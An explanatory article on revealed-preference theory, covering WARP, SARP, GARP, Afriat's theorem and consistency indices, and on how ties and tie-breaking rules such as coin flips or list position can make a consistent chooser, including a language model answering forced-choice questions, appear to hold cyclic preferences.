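# Testing whether one utility function explains a language model's choices when options are tied

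## What does it mean for one utility function to explain a set of choices?

A revealed-preference test checks whether a single utility function could have produced all the choices in a record. A utility function assigns a number to each option, and a chooser who maximises it always takes the option with the highest number. Economists developed such tests for shoppers because they could observe purchases but not tastes. Researchers have recently applied them to large language models by giving a model many small choices and looking for contradictions among its answers.

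Options of equal value are a problem for the method. When a chooser likes two options equally but has to name one, an observer can't tell that answer from a preference.

### Preferences and utility

The textbook account starts with attitudes and brings in choices later. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, imagine a questionnaire that covers every pair of options x and y. A person answers that x is better, that y is better, or that the two are equally good. The first answer expresses a strict preference for x (written x ≻ y), and the third expresses indifference, or a tie (x ∼ y). The phrase "x is at least as good as y" covers both of these cases.

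A person's answers form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for every pair of options, the person either prefers one, prefers the other, or considers them tied. Someone who cannot compare two options does not consider them tied, so their answers are incomplete. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. It also applies to ties, so if x ties with y and y is preferred to z, then x must be preferred to z.

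People often violate this condition. Osborne and Rubinstein asked roughly 1,300 people 36 such questions online about nine holiday packages, and only 15% answered without a violation. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the same hotel, food and price, but with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called these two equally desirable. Yet a quarter of the respondents violated transitivity when they also compared them with a third, slightly cheaper package, because the order of the features affected how they ranked the weekend against it.

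When a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, a utility function u can represent it, meaning that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. To construct u, we assign 1 to the worst option, or to all the worst options if several tie. We then remove them, assign 2 to the worst of what remains, and continue until no options are left. For example, if a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d, then d gets 1, b and c both get 2, and a gets 3. This procedure works because completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a worst option at every step. It fails on a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, because every option beats another and so none is worst.

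Only the order of the numbers matters. Osborne and Rubinstein use 5, −1, −1 and −17 for this ranking, which give the same information as 3, 2, 2 and 1. A chooser with ties still has a utility function, in which tied options such as b and c share a number. Ties cause difficulty only when someone tries to recover that function from choices.

### From preferences to choices

A menu is the set of options available in one choice problem. A choice function records one chosen option for each menu, and economists call it rationalizable if maximising a single utility function would produce it. With three options, four menus offer a choice (the three pairs and the full set), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein count six of them as rationalizable, one for each way of ranking three options without ties. Someone choosing uniformly at random would therefore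 pass a quarter of the time, so a pass on three options is weak evidence. For larger records, economists use consistency conditions, the axioms abbreviated WARP, SARP and GARP, instead of testing utility functions one by one.

The count of six depends on how ties are treated. Osborne and Rubinstein require the chosen option to be the *unique* best one on its menu. If they required only that it be *a* best option, all 24 choice functions would pass, because a chooser who is indifferent among all the options may choose any of them. A test that allows ties wherever they would help therefore cannot rule out any choice function.

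What one would really like to have is the choice correspondence, a record of *all* the options in each menu that the chooser regards as best. For a chooser with a ∼ b ≻ c, it looks like this:

| Menu | All the best options (choice correspondence) | One possible record of single choices (choice function) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a and b | a |
| a, c | a | a |
| b, c | b | b |
| a, b, c | a and b | a |

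Nobody can observe the middle column directly. *Inferential Choice Theory* (Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva, 2021) points out that a person picks only one option on any occasion, even when indifferent between x and y. A forced choice, which requires the chooser to name exactly one option, builds this limit into the experiment, so it reveals only one member of the best set. Someone who strictly prefers a to b could have produced the same right-hand column.

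When options are tied, a tie-breaking rule determines which one the chooser names. The rule might be a coin flip, the option's position in the list or a fixed habit. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, note that a chosen set with several members may express indifference, or may be an intermediate stage from which a later step picks the final option. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, interpret the set as every option the person would choose under some circumstance that the model leaves out. They give the order of a list as an example of information that economists too often omit.

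### What counts as a choice by a language model

Researchers first have to decide what to record as a language model's choice. Many use a forced choice between two letters. In the template from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the model reads two descriptions of the state of the world, labelled A and B, such as "You receive a pet parrot". It has to pick the state it would prefer and reply with only the letter.

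Behind the letter there are probabilities. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the standard rule that turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how far the model's output spreads beyond its highest-scoring token. Suppose only the tokens "A" and "B" have any real chance, and the logit of "A" is higher by 0.2. The model answers A about 55% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at temperature 0.25, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. Very high temperatures make all tokens about equally likely,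 which turns the output into noise.

A researcher can record a single sampled answer, which may differ from one run to the next. Mazeika and colleagues put each comparison to the model repeatedly, in both orders, and work with the frequencies. Another option is to record the most likely answer, which is what a model gives at temperature zero. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does this so that the results reflect the model's propensities and not sampling noise. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) also use temperature zero in *Incoherent Values?*, with twenty forced-choice trials per pair, ten in each order. A third option is to use the probabilities of the answer tokens. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly when a model's weights are public, and estimate the same quantities from repeated answers when they are not.

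When options have equal or nearly equal value, these records can look very different. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the temperature-zero record is A every time, so that record alone can't distinguish a gap of 0.2 from a gap of 20. Samples at temperature 1 are a mixture of As and Bs, and the probabilities show how close the choice was. Even the temperature-zero record is not guaranteed to be stable. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that the most-used programming language could still vary at that setting for both models in its temperature comparison.

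Two options of equal value can easily have unequal logits, so the logits can't be treated as utilities. Each logit is a score for an answer letter, such as "A", in a particular prompt, and it is affected by anything that makes the model more likely to choose that letter. This includes position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list or its label. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position in the menu can also change the value that a model attaches to it.

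Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tests some models both with reasoning off, where the answer is a single token, and with reasoning on, where the model first writes many tokens of deliberation. With reasoning on, the final letter depends on many earlier random draws, so the scores at the last step no longer give the overall probability of choosing A. The practical way to estimate that probability is to sample repeatedly. Foster starts every decision in a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

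A utility function that fits one kind of data from a model may not fit another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. It elicits the utilities by forced choice at temperature zero and generates the behaviour at temperature 1.0.

### Why researchers ask, and what "as if" means

A single utility function is appealing partly because it can predict a model's choices. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form 124,750 pairs. If one utility function explains the model's choices, 500 numbers summarise all of them, including choices between pairs that nobody has tried. Ajayi and colleagues connect this with trust, because people cannot rely on a model outside the cases they have checked if its choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in the next.

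People increasingly let models make purchases, investments and deals for them. As Buchanan and Foster observe, nobody can spell out in advance what they want in every situation the model will face. The model's default preferences fill the gap. If those preferences form a cycle, a trading partner can lead the model around it and charge for each trade.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is right to speak of a model's "values" at all. Mazeika and colleagues asked whether models merely repeat opinions from their training data or have values that shape their decisions, and they took the coherence of the models' choices as evidence that value systems had emerged. Ajayi and colleagues respond that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*,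 calls the strength of the emergence finding contested.

If a model passes the test, its choices match those of a utility maximiser. Showing that something inside the network represents a goal would require separate evidence. Economists have long read results of this kind as statements about behaviour only. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati, 2023) traces this reading to a 1948 article by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who held that "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", whether or not they do this calculation in their heads.

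Passing the test also doesn't show that the values are good. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that somebody who always picks the most painful option is rational in this sense. Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who has a clear idea of happiness but, through some fault in their "operating system", consistently minimises it. That person's choices are rationalizable, but the utility function that explains them is the reverse of what the person wants. In another of their examples, a person is given two job candidates' files in a pile and takes the top one without reading either. If that file is candidate A's, an observer would conclude that the person prefers A, when they only prefer whichever file is on top. Andrews treats coherence as at most a complement to other checks, since a coherent model may have terrible objectives and many different utility functions may fit the same finite set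 of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also treats the tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function in the sense that matters for welfare.

In a revealed-preference test, the researcher fixes the list of options beforehand, and each option must keep the same number wherever it appears. Without these rules, the test would be open to a more radical objection and would be empty. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* relays an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that exact history of behaviour above every other. This is true, but the rules exclude utility functions of that kind.

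Whether one utility function explains a set of choices depends heavily on what counts as the same option. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story about a diner who chooses salmon over steak, hears that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, and switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes explains this, but a ranking can if "steak from a kitchen that serves snails" counts as a different dish from "steak from a kitchen I know nothing about". Redefining the options in this way could make almost any language model's choices consistent. If "A, listed first" and "A, listed second" are separate options, choices that flip with the order no longer contradict each other. The distinction is reasonable for the diner because the snails are evidence about the steak. The order of two options in a prompt usually gives no information about them, so researchers normally don't treat it as part of the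 option.

### One tie, two answers

A model that values A and B equally may name A when a researcher asks which it prefers, then name B when the researcher repeats the question word for word the next day. The model's values have not changed, and one utility function with u(A) = u(B) explains both answers.

An observer who knows nothing else about the model might read its two answers, one for A and one for B, as strict preferences. Then A is better than B and B is better than A, so no utility function fits and the model looks incoherent. If the observer instead takes each answer to mean "at least as good as", the contradiction disappears, but it would also disappear for a model that really did prefer A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If the tied model had a habit of naming the first option listed, and A was listed first both times, it would have answered A twice. An observer who read those answers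 as strict preferences would have recorded a preference that does not exist.

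## How does the test work, and which versions of it allow ties?

The test represents each choice as arrows from the chosen option to every other option on the menu. If a chooser takes x from a menu of x, y and z, the researcher draws one arrow from x to y and another from x to z. Economists say that x is "revealed preferred" to y and z, because the chooser could have had either but took x. A choice from a menu of n options produces n − 1 arrows.

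The researcher then follows the arrows from option to option. If one choice gives an arrow from a to b and another gives one from b to c, the two arrows form a chain from a to c, even if the chooser never saw a and c together. A chain that returns to its starting point is a cycle, and if every arrow means "better than", no utility function can explain the choices that produced it.

When there are finitely many options and their arrows form no cycle, a utility function always exists. At least one option has no arrow leading out of it, which means that the chooser never took it over anything else. That option can serve as the worst, so the numbering procedure for rankings works here too, and every arrow then runs from a higher number to a lower one. The researcher therefore doesn't have to try the possible rankings one at a time, of which ten options have 3,628,800 even without ties. A computer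 can check the arrows between ten options for cycles almost instantly.

The test depends on what an arrow means. If x and y may be tied, an arrow from x to y no longer means that x is better.

### Two ways to read an arrow

Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, defines two readings of a choice. Under the strict reading, the chosen option is better than everything the chooser left behind. Under the weak reading, it is only no worse. Bouacida compares them on a record of four choices:

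| Menu | Choice | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | x → y, x → z |
| x, y | y | y → x |
| y, z | y | y → z |
| x, z | x | x → z |

The first two rows give arrows in both directions between x and y. Under the strict reading, x is better than y and y is better than x, so no utility function fits. Under the weak reading, each is at least as good as the other, so they are tied. The chooser never took z over x or y, so Bouacida places both above z. A utility function with u(x) = u(y) = 2 and u(z) = 1 explains all four choices. The chooser broke the tie in favor of x on the larger menu and y on the smaller one.

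The evidence that x and y are tied is stronger than the evidence that z ranks below them. Any utility function that explains the choices must give x and y the same value. The ranking puts z lower only because no arrow runs from z to x or y, and a chooser who valued all three options equally could have made the same choices.

The strict reading suits data in which people can choose several options from one menu. Bouacida names Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Marcel Richter (1966) as examples of economists who used it, and both allowed such choices. Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2007), in *Revealed Preference with Stochastic Demand Correspondence*, connect Arrow's approach with surveys that ask consumers to select a subset of the options. If people list everything they consider best, whatever they leave out is worse, and the strict reading is correct. In a forced choice, they must pick one option even if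 another is equally good, and Bouacida considers the weak reading especially suitable there. He prefers the strict reading where it is justified because it is the more demanding test, and he ran an experiment that let people choose several options so that he could use it.

### WARP, SARP and GARP

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) comes from a 1938 article by Paul Samuelson, who required that a person who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. In Alva and Doğan's version for menus, a chooser who picks x from a menu containing y never picks y from a menu containing x without also picking x. When every record is a single choice, two options can never each be chosen while the other is available, a condition that Bouacida's four choices violate.

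WARP only rules out contradictions about a single pair of options. Suppose someone is offered each pair from a, b and c once, and chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. These choices form a cycle, but they satisfy WARP because the person never chose differently from the same pair. Any record made up only of pairs, each offered once, satisfies WARP for the same reason. But if the person must also choose from all three options together, any choice violates WARP. Choosing a, for example, puts a above c, which contradicts the choice of c over a. More generally, Alva and Doğan prove that WARP guarantees a transitive ranking if the menus include every pair and every trio of options, or if combining any two menus always gives another menu in the record.

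Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with the strong axiom (SARP), which rules out cycles of any length among different options. For single choices from finite menus, the numbering procedure shows that SARP guarantees a utility function that makes each chosen option the *unique* best one on its menu. Similarly, according to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a shopper's purchases satisfy SARP exactly when they could have come from a well-behaved utility function that has a single best bundle for every budget. SARP therefore does not allow ties for the best option on a menu.

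Richter's version, the congruence axiom, applies when the chooser may pick several options from a menu. A weak arrow runs from x to y when the chooser picked x from a menu that included y, and the arrow is strict if the chooser did not also pick y. The axiom rules out any cycle that contains a strict arrow. Richter proved that the axiom holds exactly when there is a complete and transitive ranking whose best options on each menu are the ones the chooser picked. When the chooser picks only one option from each menu, every rejected option counts as worse, so the axiom is equivalent to SARP.

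The generalized axiom (GARP), which Sydney Afriat developed in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982, has the same form. Weak arrows mean "at least as good as", strict arrows mean "better than", and no cycle may contain a strict arrow. A cycle of only weak arrows is acceptable because it means that all the options on it are tied. Dasgupta and Pattanaik explain that GARP was meant to accommodate "flat" indifference surfaces, where a shopper regards several affordable bundles as equally good. Unlike Richter's axiom, GARP takes its strict arrows from prices, so a rejected option does not automatically count as worse.

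### What the weak reading costs

A record of forced choices from menus has no prices, so under the weak reading every arrow in it is weak. GARP cannot fail, because no cycle can contain a strict arrow. With three options, all 24 choice functions pass once ties are allowed. Dziewulski and colleagues show more generally that a constant utility function, which gives every option the same number, rationalizes any dataset, so even a language model that answered every question by coin flip would pass.

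Amartya Sen raised the opposite complaint about WARP. *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recounts his point that the axiom treats someone who switches between two equally good options as inconsistent. One remedy is to redefine the chosen set as everything the person *might* choose from the menu. This resolves Sen's case but makes the axiom impossible to refute. Even if someone has chosen y over x in 1,000 trials, x may still be in the set, because they might choose it in the next trial. A researcher can limit the number of trials, but has to decide what the limit should be.

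A test that allows ties can fail only if the researcher has some outside reason to treat certain comparisons as strict. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a general method from Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2017), which starts from an order that any reasonable chooser should respect. Suppose the order places a £20 gift card above a £10 card for the same shop. If a chooser takes a book over the £20 card, they consider the book at least as good as that card, and therefore better than the £10 card. If they later take the £10 card over the book, the two choices contradict each other even when ties are allowed.

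With an order of this kind, even a single choice can fail the test. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a person can buy claims that pay out in one of two equally likely states of the world. A claim to 1 in the first state costs 2, and a claim to 1 in the second state costs 1. Someone with 2 to spend buys one claim on the first state, when the same money would have bought an equally likely payment of 2 in the second. This purchase violates the order, although a single purchase can never violate GARP.

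Such orders are easy to find for sums of money but much harder for outcomes such as the pet parrot that Mazeika and colleagues offered to language models.

### How budgets supply strict comparisons

Because more is better, prices can show that a shopper strictly prefers one bundle of goods to another. Suppose a shopper spends 12 on one bundle when another costs 9. The shopper could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the remaining 3 adding to it. The chosen bundle is at least as good as that larger bundle, which is better than the cheaper one, so the chosen bundle is strictly better than the cheaper one. If the other bundle also costs 12, the shopper would have no money left to add to it, and the purchase shows only that the chosen bundle is at least as good.

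To state GARP exactly, write q₁, q₂ and so on for the bundles that the shopper bought, and pₜ · q for the cost of a bundle q at the prices of purchase t. Then:

- qₜ R q (a weak arrow) if pₜ · q ≤ pₜ · qₜ
- qₜ P q (a strict arrow) if pₜ · q < pₜ · qₜ

GARP holds if there is no chain of purchases q₁ R q₂ R … R qₖ for which qₖ P q₁.

A shopper who cares only about the total amount of fruit has utility x + y, where x is the number of apples and y the number of pears. Both cost 1, and the shopper has 10 to spend, so every bundle that uses up the money has a utility of 10. The shopper buys ten apples on one day, (10, 0), and ten pears on another, (0, 10). Each bundle cost exactly 10 on both days, which gives two weak arrows and no strict one, so GARP holds. SARP and Samuelson's original WARP both fail, because the shopper chose each of two different bundles while the other was affordable.

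Dziewulski and colleagues use the name WARP for a more tolerant condition, which a pair of purchases violates only if one of the two arrows is strict. The fruit purchases satisfy that version. When there are only two goods, it is equivalent to GARP, so a researcher can test for GARP by checking purchases two at a time.

Afriat's theorem explains why GARP matters so much. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units never become more valuable as they accumulate.) One direction is simple. Along a chain of arrows utility can stay the same or fall, and at a strict arrow it must fall. A cycle with a strict arrow would therefore give its first bundle a lower utility than itself. For the other direction, Afriat showed that whenever GARP holds, there are numbers uₜ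 and positive numbers λₜ that satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (qₛ − qₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle in purchase t, and λₜ converts money into utility at that purchase. The inequality limits how much better another bundle can be, given how much more it would have cost. Linear programming can find uₜ and λₜ, and the utility of any bundle q is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (q − qₜ) over all purchases t.

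The theorem allows the tie in the fruit purchases. The two bundles always cost the same, so the last term is zero and the inequalities reduce to u₂ ≤ u₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂. Both hold if u₁ = u₂. If we set both utilities to 10 and both λs to 1, the formula gives 10 + (x + y − 10) = x + y, the function we started with. The matching inequalities for SARP use < instead of ≤ when the bundles differ, so they would require both u₂ < u₁ and u₁ < u₂, which is impossible.

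Choices can still fail GARP, as in this example from *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024). A shopper with 12 to spend buys (4, 4) at prices of 2 and 1, and later spends 12 on (2, 5) at prices of 1 and 2. At the first prices (2, 5) would have cost only 9, so a strict arrow runs from (4, 4) to (2, 5). At the second prices (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so a weak arrow runs back. The two arrows form a cycle that contains a strict arrow, so no utility function on which more is better can explain both purchases.

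A more lenient condition rules out only cycles in which every arrow is strict. The survey by Dziewulski and colleagues attributes it to a 2023 paper by Dziewulski, who proved that it corresponds to approximate maximisation. Under approximate maximisation, the chooser may take an option that falls short of the best by less than some threshold, as if unable to tell the two apart. The purchases of (4, 4) and (2, 5) pass this test because one of their arrows is weak. The condition suits near-ties, where a chooser may slightly misjudge which option is better.

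#### When goods come in whole units

The budget argument depends on the shopper being able to spend leftover money on a little more of something. This may be impossible when goods are indivisible, and a tie can then lead to choices that violate even GARP. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, the utility is again x + y, but the goods come only in whole units and the shopper has 3 to spend. When the prices are 3 and 2, the shopper buys one unit of the first good. When the prices are 2 and 3, the shopper buys one unit of the second.

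Both times, the shopper bought the more expensive good, so there are strict arrows in both directions and GARP fails. Yet the shopper maximised utility on both occasions. The shopper had 3 to spend, enough for one unit of either good but not for two units of anything, so the two goods were tied and the shopper happened to take the more expensive one. Polisson and Quah (2013) showed that the problem disappears if the shopper also values something divisible, such as leftover money, because the shopper then breaks the tie in favour of the cheaper good. If a researcher offers whole items and gives the chooser no reason to value leftover money, a GARP violation doesn't prove inconsistency.

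### Measuring how badly a record fails

A single contradiction is enough to fail any of these axioms, and Chen and colleagues note that real purchase records often fail, so researchers also measure the size of the failure. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, as the most common measure. To calculate it, the researcher picks a fraction e between 0 and 1 and keeps an arrow only if the rejected bundle cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes arrows, and so breaks cycles. The index is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP, or the limit of such values. A score of 0.9 means that the purchases make sense if the shopper may waste up to about 10% of the budget.

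For example, suppose the shopper had bought (4.4, 3.2) instead of (4, 4) at the first prices. Both bundles cost 12 at those prices, but (4.4, 3.2) costs 10.80 at the second prices, which is 90% of the budget. The bundle (2, 5) still costs 75% of the budget at the first prices. The cycle disappears once e falls below 0.9, so the index is 0.9, and the 75% comparison has no effect on it. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, criticises the index for breaking each cycle at the comparison where the shopper could have saved the least.

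When one of the arrows in a cycle is exactly weak, the index gives a perfect score to a record that violates GARP. With the original bundle (4, 4), the return arrow disappears for any e below 1, so the index is 1. The table compares this case with the others, and its last column gives the Houtman-Maks count, the smallest number of choices that the researcher must drop for the rest to satisfy the axiom, here GARP.

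| Purchases | Can x + y or another increasing utility explain them? | GARP | Afriat's index | Choices to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10), both at prices 1 and 1 | Yes, as a tie | Holds | 1 | 0 |
| (4.4, 3.2) at prices 2 and 1; (2, 5) at prices 1 and 2 | No | Fails | 0.9 | 1 |
| (4, 4) at prices 2 and 1; (2, 5) at prices 1 and 2 | No | Fails | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) at prices 3 and 2; (0, 1) at prices 2 and 3, whole units only | Yes, as a tie | Fails | 0.67 | 1 |

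A perfect utility maximiser can get the worst score on Afriat's index by breaking a tie between indivisible goods, but a tie doesn't lower the index when goods are divisible.

Chen and colleagues prove that no measure can both change smoothly with the data and reserve its perfect score for records that satisfy GARP. If the shopper had bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), that bundle would have cost 12.03 at the second prices, slightly more than the shopper's budget, and GARP would have held. A smooth measure must give these two nearly identical records nearly identical scores, even though only one satisfies GARP. Afriat's index is smooth but sometimes misses a violation. The Houtman-Maks count never misses one, but it jumps from 0 to 1 between (3.99, 4.02) and (4, 4).

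Andrews offers a way around this for tests on language models, where the researcher sets the prices. Suppose the prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, independently for each question, and the model always spends its whole budget and chooses based only on the current question. Then the probability that a bundle chosen in one question costs exactly the budget of another is zero, so every arrow between different purchases is strict, and Afriat's index equals 1 only when GARP holds. Random prices also remove the tie in the fruit example. The two fruits never cost exactly the same, so a shopper with utility x + y always buys only the cheaper one. Rounding the prices to whole numbers would bring exact ties back.

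Andrews also discusses money pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could make from the chooser. In the example with purchases of (4, 4) and (2, 5), a trader could buy (2, 5) for 9 at the first prices and sell it to the shopper for 12 at the second. The trader would break even on (4, 4), which costs 12 at both sets of prices, and so gain 3 overall. These indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but like the Houtman-Maks count, they can jump after a tiny change in the choices.

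#### Counting choices and counting cycles

Measures based on money don't work for a plain menu of described options. Afriat's index, for example, needs a budget that the researcher can shrink. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) makes a similar point about survey questions where more isn't always better. The Houtman-Maks count doesn't require a budget, because it depends only on which choices a utility function can explain together.

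Ties can inflate that count under the strict reading. Bouacida's four choices get a score of 1, although a chooser with a tie between x and y would have made no mistake. Dropping either of two choices would make the rest consistent. Dropping the choice between x and y leaves the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z, and dropping the choice among x, y and z leaves y ≻ x ≻ z. The score is the same either way, so it can't be used to decide which of the tied options to rank first.

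Switching to the weak reading would reduce every score to zero, because a constant utility function is consistent with any choices. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, avoided this by letting people pick several options from each menu. Leaving an option out then counted as evidence that it was worse, so the Houtman-Maks calculation could allow ties without giving everyone a score of zero. Each of the 138 participants chose from 50 menus of gift cards, and Gerasimou had to drop about 11 of the 50 choices on average. By comparison, the most consistent of 10,000 simulated random choosers needed 25 choices dropped. Of the 100 participants with scores of 15 or less, 83 had at least one tie in the ranking that fitted them best, which a test assuming strict preferences could not have detected.

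Counting cycles is simpler than finding the smallest set of choices to drop, but ties can inflate the result far more. Suppose a chooser sees ten tied options in pairs and always picks the one that comes first in the alphabet, except that it picks the tenth over the first. That exception creates eight cycles, one through each option in between, because the chooser picks the first option over each of these and each of these over the tenth. If longer cycles count too, there are 255 in total. The Houtman-Maks count under the strict reading is only 1, and the chooser's utility function, which gives all ten options the same number, explains every answer.

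## How can tie-breaking make a consistent chooser look inconsistent?

A chooser who always maximises one utility function can still give contradictory answers when options are tied. How often this happens depends on how many options tie, which menus the researcher uses and how the chooser breaks ties. The calculations below all use the strict reading of choices.

### Coin flips among tied options

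Suppose that a, b and c are tied, the researcher asks about each pair once, and the chooser flips a fair coin each time. The three flips have eight equally likely results. Six of them each match a different ranking of the options. The other two are cycles: a over b, b over c and c over a, or the same three answers reversed. This consistent chooser therefore produces a cycle one time in four.

With n tied options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the coin flips can produce 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 different records, all equally likely. Exactly n! of these match a ranking, which gives

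P(no cycle) = n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

The denominator grows much faster than the numerator, so a long list of tied options almost always produces a cycle.

| Tied options | Pairs | Chance of no cycle | Expected cyclic triples | Most cyclic triples possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million | 30 | 40 |

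The fourth column gives the number of triples (sets of three options) whose pairwise choices form a cycle. Each triple has a one-in-four chance of being cyclic, so ten options, which contain 120 triples, produce 30 cyclic triples on average. The standard deviation is 4.7, so the number is usually close to 30.

If the researcher has asked about every pair once, counting cycles of three is enough to detect whether there are any cycles. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, note that every longer cycle in such a record of choices contains a cycle of three. For example, if the record contains the cycle a → b → c → d → a, it also includes a choice between a and c. If the chooser picked c, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if the chooser picked a, then a, c and d form one.

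M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith used this count in 1940 to measure how reliable a judge is. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible, so it equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the maximum number of cycles. A chooser that flips a coin for each pair of ten tied options scores 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 on average. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that for long lists the score approaches 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic. Coin flips make r about a quarter, so a consistent chooser scores near zero on a long list of tied options.

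Economists disagree about how rational it is to pick uniformly at random from every menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, propose a measure that rates this behaviour as maximally rational, since a utility maximiser who is indifferent between all the options would do the same. They contrast it with an earlier measure by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, which does not allow indifference and gives the same behaviour the lowest score. Under Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure, if a utility maximiser sometimes picks at random by accident, their rationality score falls at first as the accidents become more common. Beyond some point it rises again, because the behaviour increasingly resembles that of someone who is indifferent between all the options.

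### Two tied options are enough

Pairwise questions, each asked once, can produce a cycle only if at least three options share the same utility. If x and y are tied but z is not, z either loses to both or beats both, so it can't be part of a cycle. In a longer list, the chooser still picks the better of any two options that differ in utility, so a cycle can only include options that are tied with each other. Ten options that form five separate tied pairs therefore never produce a cycle, while ten options that are all tied almost always do.

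This protection disappears when the researcher adds larger menus. Suppose x and y are tied above z, and the chooser flips one coin for the menu of x and y and another for the menu of all three. Half the time the two flips pick different options, and the record violates WARP. Bouacida's four choices in the previous section are an example. Asking about x and y twice has the same effect.

In a large experiment, a single tie can be enough to make a consistent chooser look inconsistent. Suppose there are five options, with x and y tied at the top and the other three ranked below them. Eight of the possible menus contain both x and y, because each of the other three options may be present or absent. The chooser flips a coin on each of these menus, and the record is consistent only if all eight flips agree, which has a probability of 1 in 128. If x and y are tied at the bottom instead, the chooser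 flips a coin only on the menu with just those two options, so the record is always consistent.

Bouacida suggests that forced single choices may be one reason people violate WARP in experiments. When his participants could choose several of four paid tasks, only 15% always chose exactly one, even in rounds with no bonus for choosing more. Forcing a single choice would have hidden most participants' willingness to accept more than one task.

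### Comparing tie-breaking rules

The table shows what happens when a, b and c are tied and the chooser breaks ties by rules other than a coin flip. The middle column covers the three pairs, each asked once, and the last column adds the menu with all three options.

| Tie-breaking rule | Chance of a cycle in the pairs | Chance of violating WARP with the full menu added |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25% | 75% |
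| Fixed ranking, such as a before b before c | 0% | 0% |
| First listed, every menu in alphabetical order | 0% | 0% |
| First listed, order shuffled for each question | 25% | 75% |
| First listed, pairs shown as (a, b), (b, c), (c, a) | 100% | 100% |
| Second listed, every menu in alphabetical order | 0% | 100% |

Breaking ties by a fixed ranking never causes a violation, because the chooser acts like someone with strict preferences. But this also means that ties can't be detected from the choices. *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) describes a shopper who takes whichever bundle contains more goods in total and, when the totals are equal, whichever contains more of the first good. The shopper would make the same choices whether they cared about both things in that order, cared only about the total and used the first good to break ties, or were indifferent between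 all bundles and chose this way out of habit.

Hidden ties can lead to bad decisions. In an example from Bouacida, a baker on a small island can keep only one kind of pizza on the menu. Half the islanders like the vegetarian and four-cheese pizzas equally and the ham pizza less. The rest like ham and four-cheese equally and vegetarian less. Four-cheese is among everyone's favourites, but if the islanders habitually break their ties against it, it sells worst and the baker drops it.

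If a chooser breaks ties by picking the first option, the result depends on the order in which the researcher lists the options. If the pairs appear as (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a), the chooser takes a over b, b over c and c over a, which is a cycle every time. If the options are always listed alphabetically, the same chooser looks perfectly consistent and seems to rank a above b above c. Shuffling the order for each question gives each option in a tied pair an equal chance of being chosen.

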